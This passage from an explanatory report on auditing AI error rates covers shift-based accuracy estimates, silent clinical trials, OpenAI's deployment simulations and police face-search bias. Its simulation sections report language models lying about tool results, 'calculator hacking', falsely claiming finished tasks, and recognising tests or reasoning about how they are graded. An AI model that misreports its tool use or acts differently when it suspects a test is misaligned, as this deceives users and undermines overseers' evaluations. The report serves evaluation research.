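*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced a better method, average thresholded confidence. The auditor first chooses a confidence level so that the share of test cases below it equals the error rate on the test set. If the software made 8 errors on 400 test claims, exactly 8 claims must fall below that level, though not necessarily the 8 it got wrong. The auditor then runs the software on new claims and takes the share that fall below the same level as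 the estimated error rate. If 600 out of 10,000 do, the estimate is 6%.

The table shows how far two methods were from the true accuracy, on average, in their tests.

| Change from the original data | Average confidence | Average thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural changes such as a rebuilt test set | 6.0 points | 0.8 points |
| CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and similar damage | 11.9 points | 3.9 points |
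| Satellite images | 12.8 points | 2.7 points |
| New varieties within familiar classes (four datasets) | 21.6 to 29.9 points | 6.6 to 18.3 points |

The new method was much better throughout, but its estimates were furthest off when the images showed varieties absent from the training data, which is when a buyer most needs a warning. Even a 3-point error in the estimate, which hardly matters for a classifier that is wrong a third of the time, is too large for an agency with a 5% limit on the error rate.

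No refinement can make such a method work for every shift. After the change in the savings limit, for example, the software would receive the same kinds of files as before and give the same answers with the same confidence. Any method that uses only files, answers and confidence would therefore produce the same estimate, however many of the answers were now wrong.

Garg and colleagues prove that an auditor can establish an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on a new population only if assumptions about the shift determine how the correct answers depend on the new inputs. This is true even if the auditor has perfect knowledge of the old population and of the new inputs. Covariate shift is one such assumption, provided that every kind of new input also occurred in the old population. Prevalence shift is another. The two can give different accuracy estimates from the same data, so the auditor also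 has to know which one applies.

For example, the program flagged 24% of the old claims and flags 11.4% of the new ones. This drop has two possible explanations, and the auditor can't tell from the flags alone which is true. If ineligible claims have become rarer but look the same as before, 2% of the new claims are ineligible, the program's error rate is 10.2%, and 14% of its flags are correct. If suspicious-looking files have become rarer but are as likely to be ineligible as before, 12% of the new claims are ineligible, the error rate is 8.5%, and 67% of the flags are correct.

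Later work has improved the estimates without removing this limit. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) adjusted confidence separately for each class and combined several methods. Across 197 shifts in three image classification tasks, their accuracy estimates were off by 3.1 points on average, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. However, they chose a different combination for each task and measure, and a user might find it hard to choose well without correct answers to check against.

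Their estimates of precision, the share of positive results that are right, were off by 24.1 points, a serious weakness for an agency whose officers must follow up every flag. Li and colleagues recommend confirming these estimates with a modest labelled sample when prevalence differs or positive cases are very rare. Their method is meant mainly for changes in equipment, such as a new scanner, and works best when the population, the definition of each class and the prevalence stay the same. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) raises the same problem outside medicine. It notes that average confidence and the thresholded method both assume a covariate shift, but a change in a radar's surroundings can also alter how its signals relate to real targets.

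### What it costs to repair a shift

*Available Guardrails* tested several repairs on models that sort requests to a chat assistant. The assistant acts on a request only when its confidence is above a cut-off, and otherwise declines. A certification procedure sets the cut-off so that, with high probability, the assistant has correctly sorted at least 90% of the requests it acts on. Coverage is the share of requests the assistant acts on.

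When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of all requests, precision at the old cut-off fell to 75.3%. The table shows the results after repair for this prevalence shift and for a conditional shift in which some confident, correct results became wrong.

| Shift | Repair | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope share rises to 30% | Reweighting with the exact new share | 93.5% | 45.5% |
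| Out-of-scope share rises to 30% | Reweighting with estimated weights | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| 5% of confident correct results become wrong | New correct answers | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| 10% of confident correct results become wrong | New correct answers | No cut-off certified | 0% |

Reweighting corrected for the prevalence shift, but the assistant then declined more than half of all requests, which someone else would have to handle. The exact correction also required the true out-of-scope share, which a company would rarely know. With estimated weights, the assistant acted on more requests but missed the 90% target.

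Reweighting could not help with the conditional shift because every weight was 1. Using new correct answers restored precision at 5% severity but roughly halved coverage. At 10% severity, even with new answers, no cut-off was safe enough to certify, which makes sense because the new mistakes alone would use up about the whole 10% allowance.

When the correct answers change, the auditor does not always need new cases. If Parliament changes the savings limit, officers can reuse the 400 audited claims and re-mark only the 16 or so that fall between the old limit and the new one. They can do this only because they know what changed. If fraudsters start using a new kind of forged payslip, the old files contain no examples of it, so the auditor needs recent claims that someone has investigated.

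## Testing on real cases before release: silent trials and replayed records

An auditor who tests the system on real cases closer to its future use can rely less on assumptions about how the population will change. In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases, but nobody handling those cases sees its output. In a deployment simulation, the developer replays records of recent use through a new model and counts how often it fails.

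### How a silent trial works

Suppose the benefits agency connects version 4.2 of its software to incoming claims for three months. The software marks each claim and stores the result where the officers can't see it, while the officers decide every claim by hand as before. The auditor then draws 400 of these claims at random, has experienced officers work out the correct answer for each, and compares their answers with the stored results. The auditor calculates the exact interval the same way as for last year's claims, but it now describes claims that arrived this year through the agency's own scanners and databases.

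Some silent trials don't need a grader. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay*, a team at London's Great Ormond Street Hospital describes a six-month silent deployment covering 1,052 admissions. The model predicted how long each child would stay, so the researchers could check each prediction against the actual length of stay once the child went home.

In a silent trial, the model's output has to stay hidden from clinicians because it could change the outcomes used to judge it. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that predicted from ultrasound images whether an infant's swollen kidney was obstructed. They counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually needed surgery. Surgeons who saw the predictions might have operated on some children because of them, which would have made the model look right. A separate research team therefore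 recorded the predictions while the clinicians treated the children as usual.

In the developers' own test, on a random fifth of the original data, the model had an AUC of 0.90. On 523 kidneys in the silent trial, its AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing. At the chosen threshold, it classified every kidney as obstructed, so it was wrong about the 387 that were not, or 74% of the total.

The researchers first suspected a covariate shift, since the children in the trial were younger and the balance of left and right kidneys had changed. But giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was a difference in file format, which reweighting by age or side could not have corrected. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Converting the new images to JPEGs raised the AUC to 0.84.

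The researchers had used the first trial's data to find and fix the fault, so they needed new data to test the retrained model. They ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where the AUC was 0.92. The model still wrongly flagged almost half of the unobstructed kidneys, because the team had set the threshold to miss very few obstructed ones.

### A recent trial on cancer notes

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, tested a system built on a language model that reads clinical notes and records six side effects of cancer immunotherapy, such as inflammation of the lungs or heart. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of real events flagged):

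F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On 263 older notes, the system scored 0.92 for detecting current side effects. From May to July 2025, Gallifant and colleagues ran it silently on 884 new notes, where it scored 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. Part of the drop may come from a change in the measure, because the silent trial's scores also cover whether the doctor blamed the treatment and how certain the doctor was. But the researchers expected some real decline, because the new notes came from later years, used different templates and described a wider range of cases than the notes the system was developed on.

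The trial also shows how much an error rate depends on the unit the auditor counts. The system's severity grades matched the human review on 549 of the 884 notes, an error rate of 38% per note. But each note has twelve severity grades, a current and a past grade for each of the six side effects. If each failed note had only one wrong grade, the error rate was 3% per grade.

Hospitals have no agreed way to run or report silent trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review of these trials. Some researchers running them reported measures with no clinical use, and others gave no details of how the model performed in the clinic. A buyer who hears that a system "passed a silent trial" should therefore ask what the trial measured.

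### What a silent trial misses

Nobody acts on the output in a silent trial, so the trial can't show what happens when people do. A hospital in Zurich found that this limitation can matter a lot. McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues (*From prediction to practice*, 2026) built a model to predict which patients would miss an MRI appointment. Its AUC was 0.65 on held-out data and 0.61 in a 13-month silent test on 5,882 appointments. The AUC probably fell partly because the model relied heavily on whether staff had recorded a reason for the appointment, which they were doing more often than before.

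The researchers then used the predictions to target reminder calls. A staff member phoned 274 high-risk patients, and 460 other high-risk patients received no call. Of those called, 21.9% missed their appointments, compared with 22.0% of those not called. The study found no sign of a benefit, but the difference has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way by the standard formula, so the study could have missed a modest one.

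Only 158 of the 274 patients answered the phone. Of those, 18.4% missed their appointments, compared with 26.7% of those who didn't answer. The calls may have helped the people they reached, but people who answer the phone may also be more likely to turn up anyway. The silent test had shown that the model could pick out patients at higher risk, but it could not have shown how many of them would answer a call or whether a call would change what they did.

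Acting on predictions also makes later error rates harder to interpret. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes this as a feedback loop, in which the response to a prediction changes the model's observed performance. For example, if a model correctly warns that a patient is likely to miss an appointment, and the patient then attends because of a reminder, the warning looks like a false alarm.

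Studying how people use the output requires a different test. After their silent trial, Gallifant and colleagues ran a randomised study in which 17 research staff reviewed notes with and without the system's suggestions. With the suggestions, the median time per note fell from 428 seconds to 242. The share of notes on which staff graded all six current side effects correctly rose from 19.4% to 25.9%, so they still made at least one mistake on most notes.

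Agreement among the staff rose much more than their accuracy. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, it rose from 0.22 to 0.85 for one set of notes and from 0.51 to 0.82 for the other. The staff may have been agreeing with the system's suggestions, including its wrong ones, but the study was not designed to test this. The same could happen at the benefits agency if its officers will see the software's answer before they decide. In that case, a silent trial would measure the software's error rate but not the error rate of the decisions claimants receive.

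### Deployment simulation in five steps

The agency's audit of last year's claims was already a simple replay. A claim file stays the same whichever software reads it, so the auditor can feed old files into new software. Chatbot conversations are harder to replay because the user's later messages respond to what the old model wrote. If the new model answers differently, the rest of the recorded conversation no longer fits.

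Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) avoid this problem by replacing only one response in each conversation. Their method, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, has five steps.

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
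3. Search the new responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix the instructions to the grader, and measure how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

The fifth step makes it possible to check the forecast, which few pre-release tests allow. The method doesn't show how the user would react to the new response, but simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments.

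Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of failure, including hateful content, help with violent crime, invented facts and lies about what a tool had returned. For three earlier releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2), they used results that were already available. For GPT-5.4, they finalized their forecasts before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

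The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone inspected the outcomes. The published results use the April forecasts. Nobody could have adjusted those to fit the outcomes, but OpenAI did not have them when it decided to release the model.

### How good the forecasts were

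OpenAI usually tests for disallowed content with hard prompts, which are real requests that made earlier models misbehave. Of the rates that both methods covered, 13 changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the hard prompts predicted 7 (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where the test found no failures in any of the models and so could not predict a change. With smaller changes included, the simulation got 20 of 27 directions right and the hard prompts got 16.

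The simulation also forecast the rates themselves. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This strong correlation mostly shows that the method can tell common failures from rare ones, since the actual rates ranged from below 1 to more than 300 per 100,000 responses. A method that was always wrong by the same factor would have had a perfect correlation. The typical size of the error is more useful to an auditor. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or 6.7.

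The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 responses.

| Kind of failure | Previous model's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
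| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation underestimated the rate of this behavior 21-fold. Using the previous model's rate as the estimate would have been off by a factor of about three.

Assuming that the old model's failure rates would stay the same worked surprisingly well. The simulation was more accurate on 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but no better overall on OpenAI's main statistical measure. Many rates hardly changed between the two models, and for those the old rate was already a good forecast. The simulation did better where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It was more accurate on 8 of those 11 rates, compared with 3 of the other 9. But nobody knows before release which rates will change. If a forecast differs from the old rate, an auditor can't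 tell from these results alone whether the model has changed or the simulation is wrong.

The evidence that the simulation estimates rates better than the hard prompts do is also modest. The forecasts registered before release did not significantly outperform the hard prompts (p = 0.13). The April forecasts did at first (p = 0.006), but their advantage became marginal (p = 0.047) after the team corrected a mistake that had made the hard-prompt estimates look worse than they were.

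Calculator hacking was a new kind of failure that appeared with GPT-5.1. When the team later replayed older conversations through that model, the automatic search found it, so OpenAI could have caught it before release. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and the failure was fairly common and already known to the team.

### Changed traffic or an unfaithful test environment

A forecast can be wrong because people use the new model differently or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release as well as on the older ones. This gives three rates:

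A = GPT-5.4's simulated rate on conversations from GPT-5.2, which is the forecast

B = GPT-5.4's simulated rate on conversations from its own release

C = GPT-5.4's actual rate after release

The total error is then the product of two parts:

A ÷ C = (A ÷ B) × (B ÷ C)

A and B use the same model and simulation, so any difference between them comes from the change in traffic. B and C share the same model and traffic, so a difference between them points to the simulated environment. These two differences can partly cancel. In an invented case with rates of 12, 6 and 10 for A, B and C, changed traffic doubles the estimate and the environment cuts it by 40%, so the forecast is only 20% too high despite two larger errors.

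The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main fault was that they generated the responses with different software from the live product's. They have since corrected this. But an auditor can split the error this way only after release, because B and C both require conversations with the new model.

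Changes in traffic could still be a problem for another release. For the typical kind of failure, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Changes to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this variation, but it suggests that developers should replay the most recent conversations they have.

Tool use makes a realistic test environment much harder to build. An AI agent that writes code may read files, run programs and send requests hundreds of times in one task. The files have often changed since the original task, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore uses another language model to simulate the tools' responses. This model has access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions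 of network services.

The team checked the result on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. A judge model saw a real continuation and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated one for real 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is about what guessing would give. Replaying GPT-5.4's own sessions also gave misbehaviour rates close to the real ones. This is better evidence, because a simulation could pass the judge's test and still change how often the model fails. OpenAI has continued to use the method, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasts from internal coding traffic.

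A cruder simulation can still help find faults. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests AI customer service agents against simulated customers, with made-up tool responses in the same format as the real ones. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes. The tests have caught failed tool calls and a server set up without the component that reads them. Nubank relies on live evaluation before wider deployment and doesn't treat the simulated results as a forecast of performance in real use.

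### Whether the model can recognise the test

Replaying real conversations also reduces evaluation awareness, which Williams and colleagues measured in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to label each complete transcript as a test or real use. They also used monitors to search the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), and for "metagaming", any reasoning about how others oversee or grade it.

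| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the transcript a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |

The detector labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. On all three measures, the rates in simulation were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

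The detector's near-perfect score on traditional tests does not show that the model behaved differently in nearly all of them. The detector was given the whole transcript and a direct question, while a model in the middle of a task may never consider whether it is being tested. The detector also relied heavily on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. Its false alarms on real conversations mostly involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments, which look like tests.

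The written reasoning is closer to what an auditor needs to know, because it shows the model considering the test while it works. Monitors judged that such thoughts influenced the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployments. But the comparison doesn't measure how much the error rate changes when the model recognises a test, which is what an auditor would most like to know. A model could also recognise a test without writing anything about it.

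Even replayed conversations can contain clues that they are tests. In a discussion under the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one participant said that models tend to mention being tested when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly. Such surprises also occur in real use, so removing all of them would make the simulation less realistic.

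### What outsiders can do with public conversations

An independent auditor usually can't get a company's private conversations. A possible substitute is WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and users agreed to have their transcripts published with identifying details removed.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations through each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts of failure rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when the team used recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would fail less often 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An auditor could use WildChat to learn whether a failure is likely to occur in 1 response in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, but not whether its rate is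 just above or below a limit.

Outsiders also can't usually see a model's full reasoning, even though it helps a grader tell whether the model was lying or mistaken. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that errors rose more for some failures than others, and roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty.

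Estimates from WildChat are much less accurate for failures connected with agents. Sheahan and Carroll examined six of these, including lying about tools, falsely claiming to have finished a task and promising to work in the background. They report that the errors were about 37 times as large as for other failures. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold across eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, including these six. The two figures probably come from different calculations, so the finding that WildChat does worse on agent-related failures is more reliable than the estimate of how much worse.

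This is because WildChat contains little that resembles an agent's work, and a model can't misreport a tool's output in a conversation that gives it no reason to use tools. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

Public conversations let an outsider run the same test on models from competing companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the responses. For the 11 models that also appeared in published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents high-stakes test scenarios, the two methods gave the same order for 53 of the 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models, although another OpenAI judge gave almost the same ranking. This agreement between the two methods on ranking doesn't show that either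 gives the right error rate.

### The developer's data, graders and records

OpenAI chose which failures to track, supplied the conversations, built the graders and reported the results. An outside auditor could check the calculations but would still depend on the company for almost all the inputs. Using WildChat only partly solves this, because measuring how well it predicts real failures required OpenAI's private data. Its accuracy for other companies' models is still unknown.

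Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it also hides any mistakes the grader makes both times. If the grader misses half of all lies about tools in both the simulation and real use, the forecast can look perfect while the true rate is twice as high. The check after release therefore tests only whether the simulation predicts the grader's results, and someone else has to test whether the grader is right.

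The conversations also cover only part of ChatGPT's use. They come from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the main study left out temporary chats, business accounts, the coding agent, use through other companies' software and every conversation with an attached file. These forecasts would therefore not cover a benefits agency's plan to have a chatbot read scanned documents.

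Even complete records can't include uses that don't exist yet. A new tool, a more capable model or a change in the law can lead people to ask for things that nobody asked of the old model. Replaying more old conversations would not reveal how often the new model fails at these requests, and it would rarely reveal a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. If Parliament created a new benefit, the agency could invent claims to look for obvious faults, but it would have to wait for real applications before a silent trial could measure the error rate.

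## Estimating error rates for known subgroups

Suppose 1% of next year's claims will include documents in a foreign language. A random sample of 400 claims will contain about four such claims. If the software gets all four right, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate for these claims is 53%, because software that was wrong 53% of the time would get all four right about once in 20 tries. At the 97.5% level that the agency uses, the bound is 60%.

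Such a small group also has little effect on the overall result. In deVadoss's calculation, software that errs on 15% of the group's claims and 2% of all others usually passes the 400-claim audit. It passes a 1,600-claim audit almost every time, because its overall error rate is below 5% and would not reach 5% until the group made up 23% of claims.

Testing the group's own error rate against the 5% limit takes many more of its claims. Even if the software makes no errors, the auditor needs 72 claims from the group before the 97.5% bound falls below 5%. A group that makes up 10% of claims supplies only about 40 to an audit of 400, so even perfect software can't pass. deVadoss finds that the auditor needs 312 of the group's claims to give software with a true error rate of 2% in the group an 80% chance of passing. That is the smallest sample that reaches 80%, though the chance rises and falls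 slightly as the sample grows. If the auditor samples at random from all claims, the total needed is 312 divided by the group's share.

| Group's share of claims | Chance of passing with 400 claims, if the group's error rate is 15% | The same with 1,600 claims | Total claims needed to get 312 from the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.849 | 1.000 | 31,200 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.998 | 6,240 |
| 10% | 0.330 | 0.910 | 3,120 |
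| 20% | 0.042 | 0.090 | 1,560 |

### Sampling small groups more heavily

At 20 minutes per claim, officers would need 10,400 hours to mark 31,200 claims. Stratified sampling avoids most of this work. The auditor sorts the claims into groups, then draws a chosen number at random from each. If the sample has 312 foreign-document claims and 400 others, the officers mark 712 claims in about 237 hours.

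deVadoss states that the cost of a stratified audit also rises as the smallest group shrinks. That is true of the number of claims someone has to collect, but not of the number officers have to mark, provided the files show which group each claim belongs to. Collecting them can still be a problem. An agency with 50,000 claims a year has about 500 with foreign documents, but one with 5,000 has only 50.

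The auditor then has to reweight the results, because the sample contains far too many claims from the small group. Suppose the software makes 47 errors on the 312 foreign-document claims and 8 on the 400 others. The raw error rate is 55 out of 712, or 7.7%. Weighting each group by its real share gives

0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 15.1% = 2.1%

Sampling one group more heavily can even make the overall estimate more precise. Suppose a quarter of claims come from self-employed people, the software errs on 10% of those claims and 0.9% of the rest, and the auditor can check 400 claims.

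| | 300 employed, 100 self-employed | 200 of each |
|---|---|---|
| Typical sampling error, self-employed | 3.0 points | 2.1 points |
| Typical sampling error, employed | 0.5 points | 0.7 points |
| Typical sampling error, overall | 0.85 points | 0.73 points |

The equal split does better overall because most of the uncertainty comes from the self-employed claims. The best sample size for each group is proportional to its share of claims multiplied by √(p(1−p)), where p is the group's error rate. In this example, that gives an almost equal split. But the pass mark of 11 errors in 400 assumes a simple random sample, so the agency would have to agree a different rule for a stratified one.

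An audit needs even more claims to give guarantees for several groups at once. If the auditor tests ten groups and allows each a 2.5% chance of passing wrongly, the chance that at least one passes wrongly could approach 25%. Dividing the 2.5% among the ten groups keeps the total at 2.5%, but raises the number of claims needed per group from 312 to about 530. deVadoss proposes that the regulator choose the groups before the audit and that the deployer pay for the audit.

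### The test of police face searches

The National Physical Laboratory tested the Police National Database's face-search software, made by Cognitec, using photographs of 401 volunteers. Some were police cadets under 18, and the rest were actors and extras from agencies. The volunteers included 98 Asian people (53 women and 45 men), 111 Black people (60 women and 51 men) and 168 white people (82 women and 86 men). The other 24 had mixed or other backgrounds, and the laboratory reported no separate rates for them. Black people make up 4% of the population of England and Wales, so a random sample of 401 would have included only about 16 Black people.

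The laboratory searched for each volunteer among about 180,000 custody photographs, which were split equally between men and women and among the three ethnic groups. To measure false positives, it left the volunteer's own picture out of the collection and counted the searches that still returned someone. The software gives every comparison a similarity score and returns only people who score above a threshold that the user sets.

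| Threshold | Searches that found the right person | False positives: white | Asian | Black | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

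Lowering the threshold can make the disparity larger or smaller, depending on how one measures it. When the threshold drops from 0.80 to 0.70, the ratio of the Black false positive rate to the white rate falls from more than 100 to about four, but the difference between the two rates grows from 5 percentage points to 39. At 0.90 the software produces no false positives, but it finds 97.9% of Asian subjects, 91.3% of white subjects and only 86.9% of Black subjects.

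At 0.80, the overall rate was higher for women than for men (3.8% against 1.5%), mainly because of errors among Black women. Among Asian subjects, men had the higher rate (5.3% against 3.0%), though chance could explain that difference.

These figures are less precise than 3,914 independent searches would make them, because each volunteer appeared in about ten. The 9.9% for Black women has a standard error (its typical sampling error) of 2.6 points. It would have been about 1.2 points if all their searches had been independent, so the 60 women provided about as much information as 130 independent searches. The white rate of 0.04% has a standard error equal to the rate itself, because only one white volunteer had any false positives. A second volunteer like this would have roughly halved the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate. The ratio is therefore very uncertain, but the difference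 between the rates is far too large to be due to chance.

The average over all the volunteers, 2.7% at a threshold of 0.80, doesn't describe any real set of searches either. When the laboratory reweighted the volunteers to match the people whom police arrest, the chance of a false positive at a threshold of 0.70 fell from 34% to 13%. Applying the same weights to the rates at 0.80 lowers the average from 2.7% to about 0.6%, although no group's rate has changed.

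Reweighting also shows how false positives are distributed across groups. In these searches, a false positive harms the person in the database whom the software wrongly returns, and that person usually belongs to the same group as the person in the photograph. With the arrest mix and a threshold of 0.70, white men were 69% of the people searched for but 29% of those wrongly returned as the best match, while Black women were 1% and 9%.

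None of these rates is a forecast for real police searches. Most of the test photographs were clear, while police often have only a frame from a security camera. The Home Office says the real database holds about 19 million images, roughly 100 times as many as the test collection, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike.

### What the police did with the threshold

The laboratory shared its first findings with the Home Office in March 2024, according to the policing minister's answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026, *Police*). Police chiefs heard about the bias that September, and the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered forces to use a higher threshold, but reversed the order a month later. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, citing the council's documents, that forces had complained of getting fewer leads.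 The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

Nobody can tell from that fall how many useful leads the police lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed every false positive and only about 7% of the correct matches. Either most of the leads that disappeared in 2024 were wrong, or correct matches score much lower on real police photographs than on the test ones. The council could have found out which by checking a sample of the lost leads.

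The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use. But the Home Office says that at the police's threshold, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower reach that rate, and at those thresholds the differences between groups are large.

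The government published the test in December 2025. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Cognitec told Biometric Update (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*) that later versions of its software had greatly reduced the bias. The police were using version 5.5, and the current version was 5.9.

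The Home Office's main defence is that a trained user and an investigating officer check every possible match. The laboratory did not test those checks, and they don't always work. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that an inspection found some investigators didn't know they needed further evidence before acting on a match. In a few cases, officers had relied too heavily on the software. A briefing by POST, Parliament's science office, links the technology to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.

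### No errors and no significant difference

The Home Office has bought a replacement from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers and numbers of searches. Every correct match scored at least 3981 and every wrong one at most 3051, so at any threshold in between, the software made no errors for any group.

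That is a much better result than Cognitec's, but it doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. With no false positives among 60 Black women, the exact 97.5% upper bound on the share of Black women who would get at least one false positive in a similar set of searches is 6%. Differences between groups also reappear at thresholds outside the perfect range. At a threshold where the overall false positive rate was 5%, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.6% for Black men, though the laboratory did not find this difference statistically significant. Poor photographs or a much larger database could narrow the gap between the scores of correct and wrong matches.

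Comparing the two programs at similar overall false positive rates is fairer than comparing each at its best. When Idemia's overall rate was 2.0%, its rate was 1.5% for white subjects and 2.4% for both Asian and Black subjects. When Cognitec's overall rate was 2.7%, its rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. Idemia's software therefore has a much smaller disparity as well as fewer errors. In March 2026, Jones told Parliament that the police would test Idemia's software operationally in the coming months.

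The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) shows how a lack of data can make a system look fair. Live facial recognition systems scan passers-by and alert officers when someone resembles a person on a watchlist. Volunteers each walked past cameras about ten times during police deployments in London and Cardiff. The laboratory then ran the recordings through Corsight's software with a watchlist of 180,000 faces.

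| Threshold | False alerts | People who caused them | Rate for Black women | Rate for white people | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21 | 10 | 2.67% | 0% | Statistically significant |
| 55 | 7 | 3 | 0.83% | 0% | Not significant |
| 63 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | None |

Judging from the rates, one Black woman caused five of the seven alerts at threshold 55, and a Black man and an Asian man caused the other two. The laboratory rated the software equitable at this setting because the difference between groups was not statistically significant. But with only three people affected, even a large true difference would probably not have been significant. Under this rule, a system is more likely to be rated equitable if the test is smaller.

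The benefits agency's rule instead requires evidence that the software meets the limit, because the upper confidence bound has to be below it. The laboratory cites police guidance that false alerts should usually be rarer than 1 in 1,000. The laboratory expects the rate to fall in proportion to the size of the watchlist, so with 18,000 faces the rate for Black women at threshold 55 would be 0.083%, just within that guidance. Adding two standard errors as a rough upper bound gives 0.25%, or 1 in 400. If the upper bound for each group had to meet the guidance, the software would fail at this setting unless testing more people brought the bound down far enough.

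### Borrowing information from larger groups

Sometimes the auditor can't get more cases from a small group. Partial pooling combines the group's own error rate with the average over all groups:

estimate = w × group's own rate + (1 − w) × average rate

The weight is w = n ÷ (n + K), where n is the number of cases from the group. K depends on how much the groups differ:

K = p(1 − p) ÷ s² − 1

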